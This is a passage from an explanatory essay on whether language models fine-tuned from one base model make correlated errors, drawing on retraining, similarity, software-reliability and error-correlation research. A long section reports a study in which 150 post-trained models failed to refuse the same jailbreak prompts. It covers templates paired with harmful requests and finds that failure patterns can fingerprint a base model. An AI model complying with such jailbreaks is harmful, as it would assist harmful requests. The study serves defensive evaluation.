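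Retraining the last layer brought similar improvements in BERT, an early language model. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another, and could use negation words as a shortcut. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 65.9 to 74.7 percent. For detecting toxic comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6 to 70.1 percent.

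*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the retraining data are not balanced. The composition of the data mattered most. Retraining gave a large improvement when the groups were better balanced than in the original training set, and none when they were equally unbalanced. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that the original training had biased the old readout by squeezing the activations of each class together. If the effect of data balance carries over to language models, two siblings could come to rely on different features simply because one was fine-tuned on data in which a shortcut usually works and the other on data in which it often fails.

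### Why shared features may still lead to similar readouts

Models have less freedom in their choice of readout in practice than in theory, because training produces some readouts more readily than others. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) studies simple linear classifiers fitted to a network's activations. Standard training tends towards the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights. Suppose the shortcut varies five times as much as the real cue in the activations. If separating the classes takes a weight of 1 on the real cue, it takes only 0.2 on the shortcut. The squared weights are then 1 and 0.04, so training tends to favour the shortcut.

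Over all directions, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activations along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is how heavily the readout relies on that direction once all directions have been put on the same scale. Relying on a high-variance direction is cheap. Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the shortcut matched the right answer 90 percent of the time and had five times the scale of the real cue. An ordinary classifier relied heavily on the shortcut and handled the exceptions by fitting noise. Rescaling the activations beforehand, so that all directions had equal variance, shifted the classifier towards the real cue.

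This gives a fairly good reason to expect siblings to share errors. They inherit both the features and their scales, so if a shortcut is prominent in the base model's activations, fine-tuning may lead both siblings to rely on it. However, the argument is about which features a readout relies on, so a list of shared features isn't enough to support it. Two siblings could encode the same features at different scales and rely on different ones. Holstege and colleagues also fitted their classifiers from scratch to fixed activations, while fine-tuning usually starts from an existing readout and changes the activations as well.

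### Robust image models that grow alike inside

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich directly tested whether models with more similar activations give more similar answers. They studied image models trained to withstand adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to make a model misclassify it. Earlier researchers had found that these robust models develop very similar activations and proposed that studying one was nearly as good as studying them all.

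Klabunde and colleagues compared up to seven architectures at five levels of robustness on ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 image classes. As robustness increased, the models' activations in the layer just before the final classifier became more similar, which confirmed the earlier finding for this dataset. The trend was mostly absent on two smaller datasets. However, as robustness increased, two ImageNet models predicted the same class on a smaller share of ordinary images.

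That fall is weaker evidence than it appears, because the robust models were also less accurate. The most robust models averaged about 63 percent accuracy, compared with about 76 percent for the standard ones, and less accurate models tend to agree less often even when their errors are just as correlated. Klabunde and colleagues report that agreement increased relative to the range that the models' accuracies allow, although they consider the bottom of that range unrealistic. The study shows that models with similar activations still disagreed on many images, but it does not report phi, so it does not show that their errors became less correlated.

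A second comparison avoids the problem of changing accuracy. For the most robust models, Klabunde and colleagues separated the images on which two models agreed from those on which they disagreed. If different activations caused the disagreements, the activations should be less similar on the images with different predictions. Three of their four measures, which compare the overall arrangement of the activations, gave higher similarity for those images. The fourth, which compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, gave slightly lower similarity, with a difference of less than one neighbour.

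This is surprising, and it counts against the idea that low similarity marks the inputs where models will disagree. But these measures score a whole set of images at once, and the two sets contain different images. Models can also score high on the similarity of their overall arrangement while differing slightly in exactly the directions that the classifier uses. Benchmarks that compare many similarity measures could test whether others predict agreement better.

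The third experiment gives clearer evidence that the readout contributes to disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues removed the final classifier from each of the most robust models and trained a new one on the frozen activations, using the ordinary ImageNet images. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, which would normally reduce agreement. They still agreed with each other more often than the originals had, and more often than the standard models did, except in pairs that included the smallest architecture. Much of the original disagreement must have come from how the final layers used the activations.

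Klabunde and colleagues suggest that earlier layers settle before later ones, so the original classifiers learned from similar activations only near the end of training. Another possible reason is that adversarial training alters images to fool the model being trained, so each original classifier learned from different images, while the new classifiers all learned from the same ones.

These models had different architectures and were trained separately, so we can't assume siblings would disagree as much. Their classifiers also started from different random weights, while siblings usually start from the same readout. That should keep siblings closer together, unless developers give each one a new final layer, as they often do when turning a base model into a classifier. Even for siblings, though, a high similarity score at one layer does not guarantee matching answers, and the remaining difference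 can lie in the readout.

### Does having the same information imply giving the same answers?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, seem to prove the opposite. They show that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two models' representations of an input $X$. The quantity $I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is the information that $Z_2$ gives about the input beyond what $Z_1$ already gives. If it is zero in both directions, then for any right answer $Y$ that is determined by the input,

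$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(Y; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0$$

If $Z_2$ adds nothing about the input, it cannot add anything about an answer computed from the input. Almudévar and Ortega also prove a practical version that counts only the information a limited readout can use. For example, if an answer depends on whether two yes-or-no features match, a linear readout cannot get all four combinations right, but a small nonlinear network can. Whether two representations are similar therefore depends on the readout available.

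The proof is sound, but it uses "functional similarity" to mean that two representations contain the same information about the right answer, not that the models' outputs are similar. Almudévar and Ortega state that the models' predictions need not match, because they depend on the readouts. Error correlation depends on what each model does extract from its representation, and their result covers only what someone could extract. Models A and B are perfectly similar in this sense because their activations are identical, yet their errors are uncorrelated.

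The same difference affects their experiments. To compare two networks, they trained a connecting layer, called a stitcher, to convert one network's activations into a form the other network's readout can use. They then divided the accuracy of this combination by the second network's normal accuracy. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models, a ratio above 0.95 became almost certain as representational similarity approached its maximum. For A and B, the ratio would be exactly 1, because B's readout works on A's activations without any conversion. But the combined network would make B's mistakes, while A with its own readout would still make different ones. The experiments also included no transformers, which most language models use.

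The result still supports a weaker form of the inference. If two siblings have the same information and each uses it as well as possible, they should assign the same probabilities to the answers. In the original example, the best readout follows the real cue when the features disagree, because that cue is then right about 68 percent of the time. B and C already do this. Training A to make full use of its features would make it another copy of B, with the same errors.

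The exception is questions where the shared features barely favour one answer. When both features fail equally often, the ideal probabilities are 50:50 wherever the features disagree, and small differences in training could decide which answer each sibling gives. Siblings that use their features well should therefore differ mainly on such questions, while siblings that leave useful information unused, as A does, can differ on many more.

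### What if the feature is missing?

A readout can ignore a feature or change its weight, but it cannot recover a distinction that the activations do not contain. Suppose two siblings share a layer that produces identical activations for "MSO4" (morphine sulfate) and "MgSO4" (magnesium sulfate). Each sibling will then give the same answer to two questions that differ only in the abbreviation. If the right answers differ, each sibling must get at least one wrong.

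The lowest error rate that any readout of the activations $h$ can achieve is

$$e_{min} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_h\left[\max_y P(y \mid h)\right]$$

A model that uses the shared layer reaches the lowest possible error rate, $e_{min}$, by giving the answer that is most often right for each set of inputs that the layer merges. Every sibling that shares the layer therefore has an error rate of at least $e_{min}$. The siblings may still make different errors, because they may give different answers for the merged inputs.

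Siblings that both lack this feature will both make errors on these abbreviations, but not necessarily the same ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions involve one of the abbreviations, 70 about morphine and 30 about magnesium, and both siblings get the other 900 right. If both always answer as though the drug were morphine, they miss the same 30 questions and phi is 1. If one sibling always answers as though the drug were magnesium, it misses the 70 morphine questions instead, so the two have no errors in common and phi is −0.05.

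Training for accuracy favours the more common answer, so siblings fine-tuned on data with similar proportions of each answer will probably make the same choice. A sibling fine-tuned on maternity ward records, where magnesium sulfate is a common treatment, could choose differently from one fine-tuned on pain treatment records. As in last-layer retraining, the proportions in the data affect which errors appear.

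Shared errors become harder to avoid when there are more possible answers. Suppose the layer merges ten drug names, with ten questions about each, and every drug requires a different answer. Each sibling can be right about only one drug, so both miss at least 80 of these 100 questions. If they choose different answers and both get the other 900 questions right, phi is 0.88. However, their wrong answers differ on the 80 shared misses, so comparing them would still reveal a problem. Such missing knowledge is probably common in open-ended questions, where there are many ways to be wrong.

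One experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues comes close to showing a network that lacks a feature. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and trained networks to tell the cars from the trucks. A new readout could still distinguish the vehicles accurately from the frozen activations when the digit matched the vehicle in 95 or 99 percent of training images, but not when it always matched. With simpler pictures in the bottom half, such as coats and dresses, a new readout succeeded even when the digit always matched. A perfect shortcut can prevent a network from properly learning a difficult feature, but networks still seem to learn features in less extreme conditions.

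For siblings, the argument holds only if the layer remains shared. Fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers too, and the text still distinguishes "MSO4" from "MgSO4", so one sibling could learn to preserve that distinction. In a transformer, the shared activations must also include those at every word of the input, because later layers can use information from earlier words. If any of those activations preserve the distinction, a later layer may be able to recover it.

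A missing feature can also raise the error correlation without widening the ancestry gap. If the pretraining data never include the meaning of an abbreviation, a second base model trained on the same data will not learn it either, and the descendants of both base models will tend to fail on the same questions. Siblings can fail together more often than models from the two separate pretraining runs only because of distinctions that one run learned and the other did not.

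## Can siblings make the same mistakes for different internal reasons?

Two siblings could make the same mistake for different internal reasons. In the earlier example of a 44-pound child who needs 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, both might answer 440 milligrams instead of 200. One sibling, fine-tuned on school arithmetic, might do so because it ignores units and multiplies the two numbers in the question. The other, fine-tuned on the records of a hospital that weighs children in kilograms, might usually convert units correctly but treat every child's weight as if it were in kilograms.

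Someone who saw only the answers might attribute both errors to a feature the siblings inherited. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they studied whether separately written programs fail independently.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9 percent of a million random tests. But two or more programs failed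 together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently.

Some of the programs contained the same fault, but this did not always make them fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Another shared fault was forgetting that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. It caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

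Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced failures back to the code and found that apparently different logical errors had caused correlated failures. They attribute this to special-case inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. For example, three points that almost form a straight line could cause errors in one program's angle calculation and another program's circle calculation.

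Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson judged that ambiguity caused none of the common faults in their own experiment. The 48 programs came from at most 23 models, so some models wrote more than one program, and the result is not a clean baseline for unrelated models.

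### The item-difficulty model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically how programs can fail on the same inputs without sharing a fault. Their argument also applies to models answering questions. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen model gets question $x$ wrong. Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity of coincident errors, and for test questions it is the item difficulty.

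Choose two models independently. On any particular question, they both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over questions gives

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = \mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]$$

If errors were independent over the whole test, both models would be wrong with probability $\mu^2$. The excess is the variance of the difficulty, so the expected error correlation is

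$$\phi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

This is zero only if all questions are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25.

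Suppose models fail on 5 percent of the 500 easy questions in a test and 35 percent of the 500 hard ones. Each model misses about 25 easy questions and 175 hard ones, or 200 in total. Two models both miss about 1.25 easy questions and 61.25 hard ones. They share 62.5 misses instead of the 40 expected under independence, so $\phi$ = (0.0625 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.14.

Larger differences in difficulty between questions produce larger correlations. If unrelated models fail half the time on 400 questions and never on the other 600, $\phi$ is 0.375, the same as for the siblings in the earlier example that had identical weaknesses but sampled their answers. One run of each model is not enough to distinguish these two situations, but repeated runs might be, because each unrelated model could miss its own fixed set of 200 questions every time, while the siblings would miss a different set on each run.

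The model also clarifies what the ancestry gap measures. Let $\theta_F(x)$ be the probability that a descendant of base model $F$ fails on question $x$, and let $\theta(x)$ now be the average of $\theta_F(x)$ over base models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Two siblings both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta_F(x)^2$, while two descendants of different base models both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$ on average. If all the base models have descendants with the same overall error rate, then

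$$\text{ancestry gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_F(\theta_F(x))\right]}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Suppose that on each hard question in the example, descendants of half the base models fail 15 percent of the time and descendants of the other half fail 55 percent of the time. Which base models do better varies from question to question. The correlation between descendants of different base models is still 0.14, but the correlation between siblings is now 0.27, so the ancestry gap is about 0.13. Difficulty common to all the base models raises both correlations equally and cancels out of the gap, so the gap measures how much a question's difficulty depends on the base model.

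### Other sources of shared errors

Two models can share recorded errors because a question requires rare knowledge or many steps, or because its answer key is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions and fail independently, so $\phi$ is 0. If the answer key is wrong on 50 questions, the test will mark both models wrong on nearly all of those. Each model then has about 145 recorded errors, of which about 60 are shared, and $\phi$ rises to 0.31. On the faulty questions, both models will often give the same correct answer, which is recorded as a shared error.

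Siblings can also choose the same wrong answer for different reasons. For example, one might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because texts about Australia mention it so often, while another might do so because its fine-tuning data contained that error.

The test procedure can add further correlations. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as might happen if the questions need the same missing knowledge. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions and checked whether the largest eigenvalues of the resulting matrix exceeded what chance would produce. When a single model answered the questions with a separate random seed for each, he found no such groups in any of 12 experiments, although the method could miss small ones. Groups appeared when all the questions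 in one pass through the test shared a seed or worked examples in the prompt.

A shared seed gives every question the same random numbers, so a draw that favours "B" on one question can favour it on many others. Worked examples can have a similar effect. Llama-3-8B, one of the two models Ali tested in this way, tended to copy the examples' answer letters.

Reusing a sampling seed across models could be a particular problem when comparing siblings, because they usually have the same vocabulary. The same seed on the same question would favour the same words, so two siblings that were each evenly split between two answers would tend to choose the same one. Unrelated models usually have different vocabularies, so a shared seed would not align their choices this way. A study that reused seeds could therefore find an ancestry gap caused partly by the sampling software.

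Ali also compared 24 models on 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Apart from errors explained by overall skill, the largest group of related errors came from preferences for certain answer letters. The effect depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 percent of the time. Such a preference can create shared errors. Two models that guessed independently on the 200 four-option questions in the earlier example had an error correlation of about 0.71. If both always guessed "A", they would miss exactly the same questions and $\phi$ would be 1.

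To remove this effect, Ali moved the options through all four positions and counted a question as correct only if the model was right every time. Only a marginal excess of related errors remained, and it disappeared when he kept one model from each group of close relatives. Two pairs contributed most to the excess: Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. This weakly suggests that close relatives fail together for reasons other than item difficulty. But these pairs are successive releases, which may have different base models, and Ali did not test why they fail together.

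### How strongly do unrelated models' errors correlate?

Models with no common ancestry can still have highly correlated errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions and expressed each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of +2.

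Across questions, two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to only 1.10 independent answers. Two answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.591, or 0.65 after dividing by 0.906 to correct for sampling noise. Almost all the correlation between a single model's answers came from differences between questions. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on each question in each run, the remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated.

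Part of the correlation between models comes from a shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation between two models' average errors was still 0.60 to 0.69. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause either. The researchers flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key, and removing these lowered the models' typical error by only about 5 percent. Four of the flagged questions could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four.

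The average correlation was similar for pairs from the same family (0.833) and other pairs (0.825), and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). However, the study almost certainly contains no siblings, because fine-tuning normally leaves a model's size unchanged and no two of these models had both the same family and the same size. Pairs from the same generation had a higher correlation than other pairs (0.871 against 0.824, p = 0.02). This may reflect similar training data, but the analysis was exploratory and included few such pairs.

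*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found similarly high error correlations between three developers' models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have all since been replaced by newer models. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, and the pairwise error correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

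Spiro concludes that the three models act like "a single oracle with noise", but the measure makes this conclusion too strong. He defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" scored 1 and "no" scored 0, so the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half of the outcomes are "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so the error correlation is

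$$r = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

The two forecasters have nothing in common, yet their error correlation is close to Spiro's average of 0.77. A high correlation on this measure therefore need not come from similar models. This calculation does not explain the real models' result, because they did much better than random forecasts. We also cannot compare this correlation directly with phi.

### Different computations, same answers

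Networks can also reach the same answer by different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that small networks learned for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 8 + 6 = 2. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 at 180, so the sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

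The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two positions. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so finding the right line gives the answer. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two algorithms score a possible answer $c$ as

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

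where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 8 and 2, for example, is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel, which can compensate for such weak spots.

If the copies did not compensate fully, a Pizza network might fail on 8 + 2 while a Clock network succeeded. But both could fail on a sum that was too rare in their training data, even though they compute it differently. The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and attention strength, so the networks were trained separately and were not siblings.

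Kirichenko and colleagues' original and retrained bird classifiers are a closer parallel because they differed only in the last layer. When the bird matched its background, both usually gave the right answer, although the original relied more on the background. Siblings can therefore give the same right answer while relying on different cues. The experiment did not test whether siblings also give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

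### How to tell a common cause from a coincidence

One way to find out is to change the question so that only one explanation predicts an error. In the drug example, we could ask about a 20-kilogram child and a dose of 4.5 milligrams per pound. The right answer is still about 200 milligrams, since 20 kilograms is about 44 pounds. The sibling that ignores units would answer 90. The sibling that assumes every child's weight is in kilograms would now be right, because this weight is in kilograms.

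Ali's rotation of the answer options works in the same way. If models fail because they lack knowledge, they should still miss the same questions after the options move, but if they fail because they prefer certain letters, their errors should follow the letters. For the largest group of related errors, the error pattern after rotation correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the pattern predicted from the letters, and at only −0.06 to 0.16 with the pattern predicted from the questions.

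Researchers can also change the model. If a feature corresponds to a direction $d$ of length 1 in the activations $h$, they can suppress it by replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

They would do this separately in each sibling, using that sibling's own direction for the feature, on questions that both siblings had answered wrongly.

| Errors that disappear | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
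| Both siblings' | The feature contributes to both errors |
| Only one sibling's | The errors have different causes, or the other sibling has a backup pathway |
| Neither sibling's | The feature is not responsible, or both siblings have backup pathways |

An error can also disappear because the intervention damages the model. If suppressing the feature made a sibling answer four-option questions at random, it would correct about 25 of 100 errors but spoil about three-quarters of the right answers. Researchers therefore need to also test the siblings on questions they originally answered correctly, and compare the results with those from suppressing a random direction. Suppressing a feature that specifically causes the errors should correct many of them while spoiling few right answers.

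Suppressing a feature cannot test whether two siblings fail because they both lack it, since there is nothing to remove. Researchers can instead try adding the missing information to the activations. Shi and colleagues did something similar when they increased the activity of a few latents in a base model and corrected many of its errors.

Backup pathways can hide a shared cause. Suppose two siblings wrongly answer "yes" because of the same shortcut, but one of them also has a second shortcut that takes over when the first is suppressed. Suppressing the first shortcut would correct only the sibling without the backup, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the errors had different causes. Suppressing both shortcuts would reveal the backup, but researchers would need to suspect the second one already to try this.

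Researchers can also activate the first shortcut on questions that both siblings answer correctly. If both then make the same mistake, the shortcut is enough to cause it in either model, even if a backup pathway hides the shortcut's effect when researchers suppress it. This result would be a good reason to look for a backup before ruling out a common cause, though it would not prove that the shortcut caused the original errors.

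## Do siblings with the same further training fail on the same inputs?

Sibling models are most likely to fail on the same inputs when they also receive the same further training. Researchers can create such siblings by fine-tuning one base model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets choices such as the order of the training examples.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares siblings of this kind with models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, which is the comparison needed to measure the ancestry gap.

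### Refusals in 150 models

In this study, a model makes a mistake when it fails to refuse a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to make it comply with a harmful request.

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a source of text plus rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, the collection includes three one-billion-parameter pretraining runs that differ in starting weights and data order.

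Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training. Each model first learned to imitate example responses, including refusals, and then learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Chang and colleagues ran this training twice starting from each base model, with the examples in a different order each time, to make 150 models.

Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and an automated judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's share of non-refusals on each prompt, then correlated these shares between models, using Spearman's correction to remove sampling noise.

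| Pair of models | Base model | Pretraining data | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | same | same | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Separate runs, same recipe | different | same | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Separate runs, different recipes | different | different | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

The ancestry gap is 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173, and it ranged from 0.145 to 0.209 across the 25 recipes. Even the least similar pair of siblings had a correlation of 0.966, higher than the 0.857 for the most similar pair of models from separate runs of one recipe.

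Changing the data as well as the run lowered the correlation by only another 0.032. This may understate the effect of data, because many of the recipes are variants of one another, built from five groups of sources. One recipe kept only the top 3 percent of documents according to a quality filter, and its models had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models from other recipes.

A model's pattern of failures was distinctive enough to identify its base model. Chang and colleagues took one sibling from each of the 75 runs and searched the other 75 models for the one with the most similar failures. They found the right sibling every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

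### What the correlation means for a single response

These correlations compare how often models fail on each prompt over many attempts. The error correlation (phi) between single responses is much lower, because each response is partly random.

We can estimate it for the study's main recipe, whose models had an average reliability of about 0.945 with 20 responses per prompt. If $R$ is the reliability of $k$ responses, the correlation between two single responses from the same model is

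$$r_1 = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R} = \frac{0.945}{20 - 19 \times 0.945} \approx 0.46$$

Multiplying this by the main recipe's corrected correlations, 0.985 for siblings and 0.814 for models from separate runs, gives phi values of about 0.46 and 0.38. The judge labelled about 49 percent of these models' responses as failures. At that rate, two siblings would both fail on about 355 of 1,000 prompts, compared with 335 for two models from separate runs and 240 for two models whose failures were independent.

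Checking a model's answer with a sibling is therefore almost the same as asking the first model again. But a model from a separate pretraining run on the same data would be only slightly better.

A direct comparison by Chang and colleagues supports this. For each model, they selected the tenth of prompts on which it failed most often. Its siblings failed on those prompts 99.4 percent as often as it did, and models from separate runs of the same recipe failed 93.1 percent as often.

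Chang and colleagues counted complete reversals, meaning prompts on which one model failed at least 90 percent of the time and the other at most 10 percent. These occurred about once in 241,000 comparisons between siblings and about once in 480 between models from separate runs.

The correlation does not depend on how often each model fails overall. The order of the post-training examples accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in overall failure rates, the base model for 32 percent, and the data recipe for 49 percent, although these estimates are imprecise. Two siblings can therefore be weak on the same inputs even if one fails more often.

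### Removing part of the item difficulty

To remove part of the item difficulty, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that each combine one of 91 templates with one of 300 requests. For each model, they split the failure rate for template $t$ and request $q$ into four parts:

$$v_{tq} = m + a_t + b_q + \varepsilon_{tq}$$

Here $m$ is the model's average failure rate, $a_t$ is the effect of the template, $b_q$ is the effect of the request, and $\varepsilon_{tq}$ is the part specific to that template and request together. Correlating only $\varepsilon_{tq}$ raised the ancestry gap from 0.210 to 0.525. The correlation between siblings was still roughly 0.95, but between models from separate runs it fell to about 0.42.

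Removing the template and request effects can raise the gap even if siblings share no more failures than the original gap suggested, because a correlation divides by the total variation and the removal reduces that variation. If these effects contributed nothing to the difference between the two kinds of pair, they would account for 60 percent of the original variation, because 0.210/0.525 = 0.4. The gap in phi does not have this problem, because its denominator depends only on the overall failure rate.

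Even so, this is good evidence that siblings tend to fail on the same combinations of template and request, beyond any general sensitivity they share to certain templates or requests. These include combinations that models from another run usually refuse.

### Is it the seed or the run?

Separate pretraining runs normally use different seeds, so siblings might be similar because they share the same starting weights or the same order of pretraining data. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the base models twice more from its original seed.

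The new runs began with the same weights and used the same data in the same order. But parallel calculations on graphics processors do not always give identical results, and nearly all the weight arrays differed slightly after the first training step. These differences grew, and by the end, the first rerun's weights were 94 percent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

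For this recipe, siblings had a correlation of 0.985, and models from runs with different seeds had a correlation of 0.814. Models from different runs with the same seed averaged 0.844, so repeating the seed closed only about 18 percent of that gap. On harmless prompts, where refusing is the mistake, repeating the seed closed none of the gap. The average correlation there was 0.819 with the same seed and 0.851 with different seeds.

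Chang and colleagues also pretrained two models that each combined the starting weights of one base model with the data order of another. The average correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only their data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. This comparison could easily miss a small effect, because it involved only four base models and the correlations for individual pairs of base models ranged from 0.793 to 0.851.

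Siblings therefore share weaknesses mostly because they come from the same pretraining run. Repeating the pretraining recipe, even with the same seed, produces a base model whose descendants have noticeably different weaknesses.

### Could the judge have created the gap?

The automated judge often mislabelled refusals as compliance. Across the 150 models, it labelled 53 percent of responses to jailbreaks as failures, but the figure is about 28 percent after a correction based on human labels. These errors could inflate the ancestry gap, because siblings tend to write nearly identical responses and the judge may mislabel both in the same way.

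Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models, two siblings from each of two base models, without knowing which model had written each response or how the judge had labelled it. With three responses per prompt and no correction for noise, the average correlation was 0.635 for siblings and 0.479 for models from separate runs. The difference was 0.156, with a 95 percent interval of 0.036 to 0.294.

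The judge gave a difference of 0.203 on the same responses. The human labels show that the judge's errors did not create the whole gap, but those errors could still have inflated it substantially. The labels cover only 100 prompts and two base models, too few to estimate the gap's size precisely.

### Do model size and safety data matter?

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison for the main recipe with smaller models.

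| Parameters | Siblings | Separate runs | Ancestry gap | Responses labelled as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 | 78% |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 | 49% |

The gap looks smaller at one billion parameters, but the smaller models failed on most prompts. Their failure rates varied less from prompt to prompt, which can lower the correlation between runs. The trend also depends on the definition of failure. When Chang and colleagues counted only responses the judge labeled harmful, the gap was 0.064 at 150 million parameters and 0.165 at one billion. These results show the gap at several sizes but do not support extrapolating it to much larger models.

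The gap does not seem to depend on one set of safety examples. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in the first stage of post-training with data from other public sources and repeated the comparison for the three base models of the main recipe. The gap was 0.178 with the new data and 0.175 with the original data.

### The siblings differed only in the order of their examples

The study's main limitation is that its siblings are much more alike than most models with a common base. They learned from the same 866,138 example responses and the same 378,301 pairs of better and worse responses. Post-training added no new weights and did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the seed changed only the order of the examples.

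Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seed and order, changing only how the software divided the work between processors. The original and repeated models had a corrected correlation of 1.00. Changing the order lowered it only slightly, to about 0.985.

The result of 0.984 is therefore best seen as close to an upper limit for siblings. In practice, developers fine-tune a base model on different data, for different purposes and with different methods. Replacing the safety data did not test the effect of such differences, because the reported gaps compare models that shared the same safety data. Chang and colleagues also caution that they have identified base models from failure patterns only when the post-training recipe stayed the same.

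Post-training teaches refusal directly, and the training examples included jailbreaks, although the researchers removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data. Siblings might agree less on behaviour that their training examples determine less clearly.

### Two judges with different seeds

Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation in models that judge which of two responses is better. They trained two Qwen2.5-7B judges by reinforcement learning, changing only the training seed. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a group raised the group's effective number of models by only 0.11.

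The siblings were more similar than the other pairs by 0.12 to 0.15, but this difference cannot be attributed to ancestry alone because the other pairs involve models from different companies. One pair of siblings is also not enough to show how much such correlations vary.

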